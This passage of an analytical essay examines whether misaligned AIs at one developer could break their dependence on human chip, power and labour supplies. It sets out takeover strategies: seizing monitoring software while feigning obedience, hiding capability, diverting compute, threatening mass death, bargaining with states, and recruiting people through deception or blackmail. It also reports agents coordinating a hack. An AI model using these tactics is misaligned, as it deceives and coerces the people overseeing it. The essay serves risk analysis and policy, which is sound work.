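Lee also seems to be right about routine work. In a modern fab, vehicles on overhead tracks carry sealed boxes of wafers from machine to machine, and software schedules their routes. People mostly install equipment, maintain it and diagnose problems. Unwritten tricks are most likely to matter in these tasks, many of which must be done by hand.

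The incentive gets weaker further up the supply chain, as Collier pointed out. A company might spend a fortune training AI to run a TSMC fab and nothing training it to make an obscure valve for one of the fab's machines. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill such gaps. Without them, AIs that know how to run the fab could still have to stop when the valve broke.

#### What past transfers show

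TSMC's Arizona factory is a good recent test of how easily chipmaking skills can be transferred to a new country. The company announced the factory in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, citing a shortage of workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. It had also sent American engineers to Taiwan for training, many for a year or more. Volume production of advanced chips began in late 2024.

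The transfer of knowledge took a few years rather than decades, but the experts were alive, willing to teach and able to fly in when the work fell behind. Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite it as evidence.

Intel has long used a method called Copy Exactly to get new fabs working. It copies the equipment and procedures of a successful fab down to very small details, because engineers cannot always tell which details affect the chips. This is good evidence that important knowledge goes unrecorded. It also suggests that AIs could run an intact fab without fully understanding it, as long as they changed nothing. They would have problems when a part wore out and the replacement differed slightly.

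Creating a new technology takes longer than copying one. ASML delivered its first prototype EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began using them for mass production around 2019. AIs could avoid much of that work by studying existing machines, or they could make a chip like the V100, which doesn't require EUV.

#### How fast AIs could learn by experiment

Thinking faster would not speed up a wafer's trip through a fab. If a complete run takes three months, AIs that waited for each result before trying again would get only four attempts a year, and ten rounds of correction would take two and a half years. They could shorten this by trying many settings on different wafers at once, or by testing a few steps at a time, which takes days. One copy could also immediately share any technique it learned with all the others, whereas human engineers have to teach each other.

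Lee's imaginary case also differs from what the AIs would face. Lee removes only the chip workers, which leaves billions of other people to mine, drive, build and repair things. If a catastrophe killed everyone, the AIs would lose those people too. In a conflict with living humans, the chip specialists would still exist, and the AIs might try to hire or coerce a few of them, which could save years of experiments.

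AIs inside one developer would also start with little relevant training. TSMC guards its methods closely, and its fabs' records are not on the public internet. The AIs might obtain this information if TSMC used the developer's models in its factories, or if the AIs broke into TSMC's computers. Otherwise, Cotra's first reply may describe AI that belongs to someone else, because chipmakers could control the systems trained to run fabs.

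I think very capable AIs with intact fabs, willing workers and a supply of materials would probably need several years, rather than decades, to learn to make new chips, though nobody has tried anything like it. Without the workers or the materials, learning faster would make little difference.

### When deliveries stop

How soon a cut-off affects a developer depends on where in the supply chain it happens. If manufacturers refuse to ship finished servers, deliveries stop that day. If a fab starts no new wafers for the developer, chips already in production could keep arriving for five to nine months. If ASML stops selling lithography machines, existing fabs can keep running as long as someone maintains them, and the developer may not notice for years.

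Once deliveries stop, growth ends immediately. Suppose a developer has a million accelerators and expects to have two million in a year. Without new deliveries and with a 9% yearly loss, it would have 910,000, and the AIs would have less than half the hardware they had planned on. New data centers would stand empty, and plans to train much larger models would have to wait or depend on better software.

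Chipmakers might lose little by refusing to supply one developer. While demand exceeds supply, they can sell the same capacity to that developer's competitors, which would also increase the computing power available to outsiders.

The existing AIs, however, would keep running on nearly all of their hardware. A halt in deliveries could stop a plan that required many more copies, but if the AIs needed only the copies they already had, they would have years to carry out their plan, and the halt might alert them that people had become suspicious. Outsiders who wanted to stop those copies quickly would have to cut off their power or cooling.

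## Whether outsiders would notice and cut the supply

Cutting off power or cooling would stop nearly all the AIs within days, but someone would first need a reason to do it. A utility won't disconnect one of its largest customers over a danger nobody has noticed. Premise 4 of the dependence argument, that outsiders would notice a conflict and stop the supplies, therefore depends on what they know.

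### Supplying AIs that seem to work normally

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman explains how outsiders could fail to notice that anything was wrong. In his central case, the AIs secretly gain control of the servers they run on, including the software meant to monitor and restrain them. They don't need to escape to other computers. People get good reports, believe that the AIs share their goals and keep supplying them with power and chips. Shulman compares this to a Potemkin village, a false front.

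The AIs have a reason to appear obedient, because they depend on a limited number of large data centers in known locations, and open conflict would put those buildings at risk. If the AIs wait, people will build more fabs, computers and robots, which the AIs can later control. Governments that distrust each other may approve largely automated armies to avoid falling behind. The takeover then begins when those armies disobey an order.

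In Shulman's case, people themselves build the replacements for the AIs' outside supplies. This shortens the time in which cutting off those supplies would work, and people don't know that their time is limited.

In Karnofsky's version, the AIs at a single company seem to be busy making money for it while they use its servers as their headquarters or prepare a headquarters elsewhere. They might only have to keep up the deception until they had recruited some important human allies.

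The company would soon notice if its AIs only pretended to work, because they would stop producing usable code. They could avoid this by doing nearly everything asked of them and keeping a small share of the hardware for themselves. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computers could support 7 million digital workers, in which case 1% of that capacity would support 70,000.

Shulman's scenario doesn't fully apply to AIs inside one developer. It assumes that all the world's AIs are working against people, leaving people no honest AI to consult. One developer's AIs could not count on that, because competitors would have their own AI that could check code, accounts and shipments. The robots and armies in the later part of the scenario would also have to run on software that the developer's AIs had written or could break into.

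Even gaining control of the servers would be hard for the AIs. Before they had it, according to Shulman, they would be in an "astonishingly difficult" position, because they would have to produce good work wherever people might check it, including good plans for preventing an AI revolt. Shulman put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

Two recent incidents give some idea of how outsiders react to warning signs. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of isolated OpenAI agents used unsanctioned message boards to coordinate a large hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Another OpenAI agent got into the data portal of Australia's public health system. People found out about both, so AIs can't always hide what they do. Yet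 in September OpenAI was about to open its 1.4 GW campus in Texas, so the incidents had evidently not scared off its suppliers. Karnofsky had predicted that scattered cases of AIs causing trouble would not make the world stop using them.

### Hidden goals and visible factories

People would notice AIs making chips or running their own electric grid much more easily than they would notice hidden goals, as Heninger argued in the AI Impacts post.

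The argument that outsiders would notice is convincing for a secret project. Nobody could install a power plant like the one at OpenAI's Texas campus unnoticed. The engine manufacturer would know about the order, local officials and neighbors would see the construction, and the pipeline company would have to deliver the gas. A secret chip factory would be even harder to hide, because ASML would want to know who was buying an EUV machine and why.

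AI companies already build large data centers openly. More than $500 billion has gone into new AI data centers in the United States, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan declared their construction a national security imperative. A supplier that received an order for hundreds of gas engines would think the company was doing the same as its competitors. The order would raise suspicion only if the company's managers had not approved it or could not explain it.

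A site's power draw shows even less about the AIs' purposes. The utility can measure how much electricity the site uses, but an accelerator at full load draws about the same power whether the AI running on it is planning a takeover or answering customers' questions. If 70,000 hidden workers ran on hardware that was already busy, the electricity bill would look the same. Metering would be more useful for finding AIs that had moved elsewhere. A warehouse that suddenly began drawing 10 MW would attract attention, although its tenant might claim to be mining cryptocurrency.

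Heninger also expected AIs to test their skills before relying on them, and thought people would notice. Heninger considered it obviously dangerous to ask an AI to prove that it could recreate itself, for instance by designing self-copying spacecraft. But smaller tests can look like ordinary business. Cotra suggested that AI companies might train their systems to run chip factories because it would be profitable, and a utility might ask an AI to plan its repairs. One commenter on the post complained that Heninger never looked at these problems from the AI's side and so overlooked obvious ways to ease them. Practicing on work that customers had requested would be one such way.

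Physical evidence therefore protects well against AIs that have to build something nobody else wants, but much less when people want the same power plants and factories for their own reasons, as they do in Shulman's case.

If the AIs waited for people to build everything, someone might discover them, or the developer might replace them with a later generation that had different goals. Shulman thinks some AIs might therefore act early, before they had robots and factories to rely on. He concedes that they would be most vulnerable in this period, because people could still destroy the servers, and that large server sites are identifiable.

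### Regulating the supply chain beforehand

Patel asked whether complex supply chains would make it easy to disrupt the AIs. Shulman answered that a centralized supply chain mainly offers protection by giving governments an opportunity to regulate before the AIs become dangerous. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so governments could attach conditions to the chips' use, such as a safety inspection before any training run much larger than earlier ones.

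Governments have some power to cut the supply. US export controls have made it harder for China to get AI chips, though smugglers get some through. But those controls restrict who receives the chips, and a misaligned AI population could run on chips its developer had bought or rented legally. The Future Society, an AI policy organization, says no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. California, New York and the European Union require developers to report AI incidents, but the United States has no federal plan for responding when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

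Executive Order 14409 comes a little closer to Shulman's inspections. Under the order, US security agencies test models' hacking abilities against a classified standard. If a model meets the standard, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the model is released to selected partners, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. Participation is voluntary, and the access could come too late for this scenario, because AIs kept inside the lab could work there for months before any release, or without one.

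In September, Senate negotiators were discussing stronger measures. They wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and the federal government the power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Shulman warned that governments could regulate and still set safety standards too low. Officials would have to choose between experts who disagreed, and fear of foreign competitors could persuade them to accept weaker standards. The rules would also have to come before the AIs controlled their servers, because after that the AIs might be manipulating the company records that inspectors relied on. The supply chain gives governments a good opportunity to regulate, but by late 2026 they had made little use of it for this purpose.

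### Who would decide to cut them off

If an engineer finds computing time that is not assigned to any project, someone has to decide whether it is an accounting error or an emergency, and there is no agreed way to do so. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

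Detection depends mainly on the developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards. Outsiders do little independent checking, and a model may behave differently during a test. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources, consider making companies report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

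The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of five warning levels. Level 2 covers isolated incidents, and level 4 covers widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment. The scale suits AIs whose behavior gets steadily worse. But AIs that hid their intentions well might cause very few incidents, keeping the warning level low until they were ready to act.

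#### RAND's simulated crisis

RAND has also studied how officials might make such a decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and researchers filled the rest. At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government doesn't know who is responsible.

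The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war and try to preempt further Chinese action, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks quickly, and they could hardly do both. They found a few measures worth taking whoever was to blame, including isolating data centers that might be compromised.

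In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and begun taking control of factories. Many participants thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They also thought the government was poor at shutting down selected systems, and they were unsure which infrastructure to unplug first.

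If the AIs were confined to one developer, officials would have far fewer places to search, but there might be no attack to alert them. If officials did become suspicious, they could cut the developer's data centers off from the outside world before they knew who or what was to blame. The AIs would still be running, so officials would then have to decide whether to shut off the power.

#### The cost of a false alarm

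The developer's importance could make officials hesitate. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The government had backed the model's developer, and acting against it meant admitting a failure and harming a strategic asset. The government also had to rely on whatever information the developer chose to share. Without agreed thresholds, participants spent time debating whether they were facing a crisis.

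The culprits in that exercise were human, but the political difficulty would be much the same with misaligned AIs. The financial cost of a mistaken shutdown is easier to estimate. If a gigawatt of AI computers earns $100 billion a year, the top of the range mentioned earlier, switching it off for a day would cost about $270 million. That would be worthwhile for society if it had a one in 3,000 chance of preventing a trillion-dollar disaster. But the developer and its customers would bear most of the cost of a precaution that benefits everyone, so a developer deciding alone would probably wait for stronger evidence than the public would want.

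The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability, as Stan (2026) explains in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. A switch that depended on the developer's own software might fail if AIs controlled that software, but a utility could still cut the power to a site on the grid.

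China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This makes officials there more likely to recognize such an incident as an emergency, but they would still have to detect it.

### Stopping a global AI and stopping a few sites

Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, later considered three ways the United States might respond alone and at short notice to a dangerous AI that had spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) finds none of them reliable.

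One is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, producing an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics on the ground. A single warhead would produce a strong enough pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometers. The world has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

(0.1 × 150,000,000) ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations.

Nobody knows how much damage the pulse would do to computers indoors. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken it about tenfold, and large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded. The pulse could also wreck the power grids that people need, and other nuclear powers might mistake the operation for a first strike.

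Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate, but no one can shut it all down from one place. The system that turns website names into numerical addresses depends on root servers run by 12 organizations, nine of them based in the United States. If all the root servers stopped, stored copies of the addresses would keep much of the system working for about a day, and the AI could use numerical addresses directly. To break the physical connections, people would have to disable more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks join, and cut hundreds of undersea cables.

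The remaining option is to deploy specialized AI against the rogue AI, either to use up the computing power it needs or to find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other options but calls it highly speculative. An AI powerful enough to defeat the rogue AI might also escape human control.

The assumptions behind this pessimism don't apply to AIs confined to one lab. Vermeer's AI has already spread around the world, or is about to, and can survive without human maintainers. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centers, but writes that they would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse where authorities can identify specific targets. AIs that run at a few known sites, and depend on people to keep those sites working, are much easier to stop.

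*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan that uses this difference. It targets what AIs need to survive, including data centers, networks, robots, factories and power, and scales the response to the danger. The mildest measures affect at most one facility. Stronger ones shut down particular computing clusters or cloud regions. Only the most extreme shut down power and industry widely, which could harm billions of people and would require very high confidence that the threat was real. Shutting down several rented campuses would fall in the middle level, so officials could act on weaker evidence than they would need to black out a country.

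Outsiders might not have long to cut the supply, however. Gruetzemacher describes a short window when a capable AI has begun to operate independently but still needs computers that people can identify. The window closes once the AI has spread. Shulman told Patel that storing copies of an AI is cheap. Running them elsewhere can take a lot of hardware, though. A model with 80 terabytes of weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, would need at least 500 chips with 160 gigabytes of memory each. The AIs could make a smaller version that ran on fewer chips, but it would lose some abilities.

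Outsiders would therefore do best to cut off all the developer's sites at about the same time, before AIs at one site could react to the loss of another. The cloud companies could tell them where the sites were. The outsiders would have to plan the operation without using the developer's email or any other system the AIs might be able to read, and they would have to go ahead despite any threats.

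Cutting the power would stop the AIs but leave their weights in storage. Gruetzemacher warns that restoring service without first removing the threat would bring back the danger. People would have to keep the computers off until they had erased or replaced whatever they could not trust, and the developer would lose income every day until then.

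## How threats and bargains could turn dependence into leverage

AIs that depend on outsiders for power and chips don't have to replace those supplies if they can use threats or bargains to keep the outsiders from cutting them off. A bank robber with hostages depends on the police for food and electricity, but the police may keep providing both to protect the hostages. This is an objection to premise 5 of the dependence argument, which is that no threat or bargain would keep the outsiders from acting.

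In his conversation with Patel, Carl Shulman gave the fullest account of how threats and bargains might turn dependence into leverage. He was describing a scenario in which the AIs act early, while people could still destroy the servers.

### From threats to offers

In Shulman's scenario, once the AIs control their servers, they show governments that they can carry out a threat of mass death, which puts them in a position like that of a nuclear superpower. A government that was ready to destroy the server sites must then decide whether to do so even if most of its citizens might die as a result. Shulman doesn't think this threat is enough for the AIs to take over the world, but thinks it could deter many of the measures people would otherwise take against them.

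The AIs use the pause to build robots and infrastructure that can survive without humanity. They demand only that people leave them alone, and they may promise to treat everyone well afterwards. They no longer need the threat once their existing supplies would last until they finish the replacements.

The AIs could also offer advanced technology to states that have fallen behind in AI, in return for workers, robots and server farms that the AIs would control. These states might give a lot to catch up. Neither side would trust the other, but the AIs could start with technology whose value the state could check immediately.

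Rivalry between states makes the offer harder to refuse. If a government turns it down, the leading powers may pull further ahead or a neighbor may accept the same terms. The government might agree to a deal it considers dangerous because refusing wouldn't prevent the danger. States that accepted could soon become too strong for others to attack safely. Shulman doesn't think any of these methods would be decisive on its own and expects the AIs to combine them.

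Combining threats with promises makes sense in bargaining theory. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, explains that threats work best for stopping someone from acting, while promises work best for getting someone to act. A threat meant to deter can stay in place with no deadline. The AIs could use such a threat to protect their servers, but to get new ones built, they would do better to offer a state payment.

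Both steps would be harder for AIs confined to one developer than for the AIs Shulman describes. They would need outside help to make the threat real, and anyone they approached might report them. Their technology would also be worth less, because a competitor could sell the state a model nearly as good.

### Heavy losses or permanent subjection

Patel objected that a government should prefer losing most of its population to losing all power to the AI, since the threat is obviously meant to achieve a takeover. Shulman answered that leaders would be choosing between dying now and living on with an uncertain future, in which they might catch up with the AIs or find that the promises were true.

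A simple decision rule helps to locate the disagreement. The authorities should cut the supply if

D + pH < qL

where D is the cost of the shutdown itself, p is the chance that the AIs carry out their threat if the supply is cut, and H is the harm that would do. On the other side, q is the chance that waiting ends in a takeover and L is the loss if it does. The table measures all losses on a scale where a takeover counts as 100. It accepts Patel's ranking by making the threatened harm only half as bad.

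| | Officials doubt the threat | Officials believe the threat |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 |
| p | 10% | 60% |
| H | 50 | 50 |
| Expected loss from cutting, D + pH | 6 | 31 |
| q | 20% | 20% |
| L | 100 | 100 |
| Expected loss from waiting, qL | 20 | 20 |
| Better choice | Cut | Wait |

So even if Patel is right that subjection is worse than mass death, a government may still do better to wait. It would need to believe a takeover was more than 31% likely to justify defying the threat in the right-hand column, compared with 6% for the threat in the left-hand column.

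The rule makes both options look better by assuming that cutting the supply ends the danger, although copies might survive elsewhere, and that the AIs do no harm while people wait. It also treats humanity as a single decision-maker. If the AIs threaten only the country that hosts their servers, that country bears most of D and H while the whole world shares L, so other governments might want it to cut the supply when its own leaders would not.

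Officials would struggle to estimate these numbers. In the crisis exercises run by Smith and colleagues, participants wanted emergency measures but did not know their side effects on the economy and society, which are a large part of D. They also wanted to better understand a rogue AI's motives, which they would need to do to estimate p and q.

### Why doubt favors delay

Doubt about q favors waiting, partly because the losses from a shutdown are immediate and the evidence of hidden goals is easy to dispute. If an official in the left-hand column persuades colleagues that q is 5% instead of 20%, the expected loss from waiting falls from 20 to 5, and the group decides to wait.

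Even officials who keep their estimate at 20% may want to investigate first. Suppose they think q is equally likely to be 2% or 38%, which averages 20%, and that an investigation would tell them which. If it is 2%, they leave the AIs running and expect a loss of 2. If it is 38%, they cut the supply and expect a loss of 6. The average is

(0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 6) = 4,

which is better than the 6 they expect from cutting the supply at once. The delay has its own risk, because the AIs might secure their supplies before the investigation ends. If q is 38%, missing the chance to act raises the expected loss from 6 to 38. Investigating is then worthwhile only if the chance of being too late is below one in eight.

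That calculation assumes that the investigation works. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In the paper's model, people would halt a highly capable AI if they recognized it. If such AIs are not too common and hiding their ability has little downside for them, all of them hide it, whether or not they share human goals. People then can't use tests to decide when to act. Officials who relied on those tests would take the risk of delay and still be left with the same 20%.

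An open threat of mass death removes much of the doubt about whether the AIs are hostile, so q should go up along with p. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes a deliberately simple scenario in which an AI kills 1% of the world's population and frightens the rest into submission. Such an attack would make later threats more believable. But if it raised p from 10% to 60% and q from 20% to 50%, the expected loss would be 31 from cutting the supply and 50 from waiting, so the AIs' threats would lead to a shutdown.

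Smith and colleagues saw a similar reaction. When participants were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they leaned toward more aggressive responses, including preventive measures that would also be disruptive. The AIs might try to counter this by promising good treatment, which would make a takeover seem less terrible and so reduce L. The promise would have to be quite convincing, because the AIs would have just threatened to kill the people they were making it to.

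### Finding a state that would accept

Patel also doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help AIs build robot armies, and hoped that even China and Russia would refuse. But Patel conceded that the AIs could pretend to be people, such as a criminal group looking for a server farm.

Shulman replied that one might hope so, but the AIs would have plenty of arguments. They could say that they had never elected the officials who governed them, that they had nothing against humanity, that keeping people alive would take few of their resources, and that another state would accept their offer if this one refused. They might also threaten leaders personally, and they could negotiate better than the best human politicians.

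Patel then gave a human example, Lyndon Johnson, who spent decades persuading southern segregationists that he was their ally. They helped him rise, and as president he did the opposite of what they expected.

Shulman's example was the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The Spaniards had better weapons but were so outnumbered that they would have lost a straightforward war against the Aztec empire. Local groups that resented Aztec rule joined them and made up the overwhelming majority of the army that overthrew it. Afterwards, the Spaniards gradually subjugated their allies too.

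Hernando Cortés set out in 1519 with only 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Smallpox helped the Spanish greatly, killing thousands in the Aztec capital in 1521. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* attributes the city's fall as much to the epidemic as to military strength and strategy. It adds that Cortés then asserted Spanish authority over the groups that had fought beside him.

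This is good evidence that people will join a dangerous newcomer against a rival they already hate, but weaker evidence about AIs that depend on their allies. Cortés's soldiers could find food and carry their own weapons, whereas AIs in a borrowed data center would need the host's electricity and technicians every day. Once the host had the technology it wanted, it could cut the power. To prevent this, the AIs would have to keep offering something new or make the host afraid to cut them off.

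But the AIs would gain if they could choose between hosts. Mohseni shows that when an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, competition drives each group's share down to what it would get with no deal, however badly the AI needs the supply. If three states each have a suitable site, they may compete to offer the AIs better terms, and humanity would lose much of its bargaining power.

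A coalition that controlled all the sites could avoid this by negotiating as one supplier. Its members would have to trust each other during a crisis, when each might be getting private offers. In all four exercises run by Smith and colleagues, participants wanted a back channel to China, set up before any emergency, to coordinate against a rogue AI. They also wanted ways to stop other states from exploiting the crisis.

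### Whether the AIs would carry out the threat

Humanity has managed without AI before, but the AIs in this scenario still need people to keep them running. Heninger's suicide argument therefore applies to the threat as well, which suggests that governments could refuse to give in, expecting the AIs not to carry it out.

But as the economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a threat can work no matter how much carrying it out would hurt the person making it, as long as the other side believes it. Nuclear deterrence has depended on this for decades. The AIs would have to convince governments that they would carry out their threat, and how easily they could do that would depend on what they had left to lose.

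Suppose the AIs make a threat to get a new data center and a government refuses. They still have their electricity and existing computers, and would lose both by carrying out the threat. They would do better to back down, so the government has good reason not to believe them. If the government is instead about to cut off all their electricity, they will lose everything whether or not they carry out the threat. Carrying it out would gain them nothing, but they might still do it out of something like revenge, or because they had arranged beforehand to be unable to back down.

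Outsiders could gain leverage over the AIs by leaving them something to lose. They might shut down a tenth of the sites, wait, and then shut down another tenth. At each step the AIs would have more to gain by restraint than by carrying out their threat, but those at the remaining sites would have time to react. Governments could also promise to keep the AIs' weights in storage and perhaps run them again later under supervision. If the AIs believed the promise, they would have a reason for restraint even when facing a complete shutdown.

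#### When destruction would not deter them

Shulman argued that the prospect of mutual destruction might not deter AIs as well as it deters people. Developers constantly create and destroy copies of an AI during training, so goals that persist through this process are unlikely to include much concern for any one copy's survival. Patel compared the copies to worker ants, which readily die to save their queen.

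Not caring about individual copies helps an AI only if some copies would survive and could carry on, just as ants that die for their queen need the queen to live. If every copy runs on electricity from the same human-run grid, killing the workers would shut down every copy. Shulman had in mind a base able to rebuild industry, and conceded that with current technology it would have to be very large. Without such a base, AIs with long-term goals would lose everything they were trying to achieve by killing the workers.

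An AI that cares only about the next few days, or mainly wants to prevent something that people would do, could find a threat worth carrying out even if no copy of it survived. The argument that carrying out a threat would be suicidal also weakens if the AIs threaten people whose work they don't need. For example, a site with secure power and repairs could run for years on its existing chips after a disaster in another country stopped the supply of new ones.

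The AIs could also take a middle course and carry out a smaller threat to make people believe a larger one. *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains that carrying out a threat makes later ones more credible but rules out future trade with the victim. An ordinary extortionist may be able to do without that trade, but AIs that still depended on the victim for electricity could not.

#### Making it impossible to back down

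The AIs could make their threat more believable by giving up the ability to change their minds. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* discusses agents that bind themselves to constraints another agent can verify, for instance by handing their remaining decisions to a successor. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make binding promises, which people want AIs to have, would also make extortion more effective. In its example, a ransomware victim is more likely to pay if the hacker can guarantee to restore the locked data.

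Such commitments may be credible only if people can't interfere with them, which is a problem for AIs whose servers are in buildings that people can enter. Governments would also have trouble checking a commitment on computers they no longer trusted, so even a fully binding commitment might not persuade anyone.

A government could try the same method by committing in advance to cut the power no matter what the AIs threatened. If the AIs believed this, they would gain nothing by making the threat. But a rule that left no room for judgment would be dangerous if the alarm were false, or if the AIs had already bound themselves to carry out the threat, because then neither side could back down.

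### Why a bargain might not last

If a conflict would be disastrous for both sides, they should be able to find a deal that both prefer. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, explains this with a standard model from the study of war. Two sides can divide a pot of resources or fight over it, and fighting destroys part of the pot. If each has a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20%, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original pot from fighting. Both would therefore do better with any split that gives each side more than 40%.

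The deal can become impossible if the AIs and people disagree about who would win. Suppose the AIs put their own chances at 70%, while people put humanity's at 60%. The AIs then want at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the pot and people want at least 48%, which adds up to 104%. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure, there has never been a war between AIs and people, and both sides would have reasons to bluff. People may also be overconfident and refuse to believe that they could have to bargain with an AI at all.

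Two sides that agree on their odds of winning a conflict may still fail to reach a bargain if those odds are changing. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls the inability to make credible threats or promises a "commitment problem". A rising power has this problem with promises because it may demand better terms once it is stronger. The other side may foresee this and attack while it still has a chance. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

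Shulman's pause has this problem in an extreme form, since the AIs would use it to end their dependence on people. Goldstein similarly argues that it is hard to compromise over an off-switch, because keeping it would leave the AIs weaker in every later negotiation and giving it up would leave them stronger. The model applies best to AIs whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. Goldstein thinks vastly stronger AIs would have no more need to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants.

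Mohseni works out how much protection dependence gives people when the AI does not care about them. They have two kinds of leverage, which are the share of its output the AI would lose without their help and the share they could destroy if bargaining failed. The AI will accept a deal that leaves people better off than before AI only if

loss of human help + cost people can impose > share of resources people need.

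Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, so people need only 20% of the total to live as well as before. If the AI would lose 50% of its output without people, and people could destroy another 10%, their leverage is 60% and a good deal is possible. If robots reduce the loss from doing without people to 10%, and better defenses reduce what people could destroy to 5%, their leverage is only 15%. The AI then has no reason to accept a deal that gives people the 20% they need to live as well as before.

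If people have enough leverage over an AI, they can get a good deal, but they aren't guaranteed one. In Mohseni's model, an AI that bargains hard enough can leave people worse off than before even while it depends on them completely. It has to give them only what they could get if bargaining failed or enough to keep them working, whichever is more. A threat of mass death makes failure much worse for people, so they might accept terms they would otherwise reject and keep running the power plants.

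Mohseni recommends getting binding commitments from AIs while people can still halt their development, because the AIs would have more power over the terms later. Even an early commitment would have to remain binding on AIs that might eventually outwit whoever enforced it.

A bargain that kept the dependence in place would be easier to enforce. People might keep supplying electricity and cooling as long as the AIs received no new chips, robots or power plants. Inspectors could check those conditions much more easily than the AIs' intentions, and outsiders could still cut the power if the AIs broke the agreement. But better software would let the AIs grow more capable on the chips they already had, so the balance of power would keep shifting while the agreement held.

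## Recruited people, robots and small bases as substitutes for outside workers

AIs that failed to reach a deal with their suppliers might try to do without them. Supplying fuel, spare parts and new chips takes many people's work, so the AIs would mainly need a substitute for human labor. They could recruit their own workers, use robots, or move to a base small enough for a few machines to maintain.

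### Recruited allies and hired hands

In Karnofsky's account, the AIs recruit human allies to rent headquarters for them, using deception, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment under AI rule. They also give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money. Because the property officially belongs to people, the authorities would have trouble recognizing the danger. The AIs could also split up among several headquarters.

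Shulman told Patel that AIs could steal money, as the North Korean government does, and use it to hire people over the internet under false pretenses. Patel objected that a human has to open the bank account and that the financial system has many delays and rules. Shulman answered that stealing tens of billions of dollars wouldn't build a national army, but it would pay for quiet, illegal jobs.

Renting servers is a job of about that size. An ally who rents space in an ordinary data center also gets electricity, cooling and repairs, and the staff think the ally is just another customer. Outsiders would then have more places to search, but the AIs would still depend on the same kinds of utilities, technicians and chipmakers.

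Keeping a large site running after outsiders had decided to shut it down would take many more recruits. A 1 GW campus might have 500 workers. At $100,000 each, they would cost $50 million a year, which is tiny compared with the revenue the computers could generate. Secrecy would be harder. If each recruit had a 1% chance of reporting the AIs, ten recruits would all keep quiet about 90% of the time, but 500 would do so less than 1% of the time. AIs that needed a whole workforce would therefore do better to hide their plan from the workers and send them ordinary work orders in the company's name, though this would stop working once the company or the government told everyone to go home.

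### Workers with cameras and earpieces

Recruits might not need any expertise. In the conversation with Lee, Cotra describes a milestone before full self-sufficiency in which a thousand people wearing head cameras and earpieces do unskilled physical work. The AIs see what the workers see and tell them what to do, so nobody has to be a trained chip engineer.

Lee agrees that AI could direct a workforce like this a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but hopes people would refuse to live that way. An AI could tell a worker through an earpiece which bolt to loosen, but a good weld takes practice, and a beginner's mistake with high-voltage equipment can be fatal.

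The two disagree about how many workers the AIs would need. Cotra guesses that they would need tens of millions today. Lee thinks they would still need tens of millions of people even with AI giving all the instructions. Lee argues that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AIs wouldn't need people, because they could use robots that broke down once a week and constantly repair or replace them.

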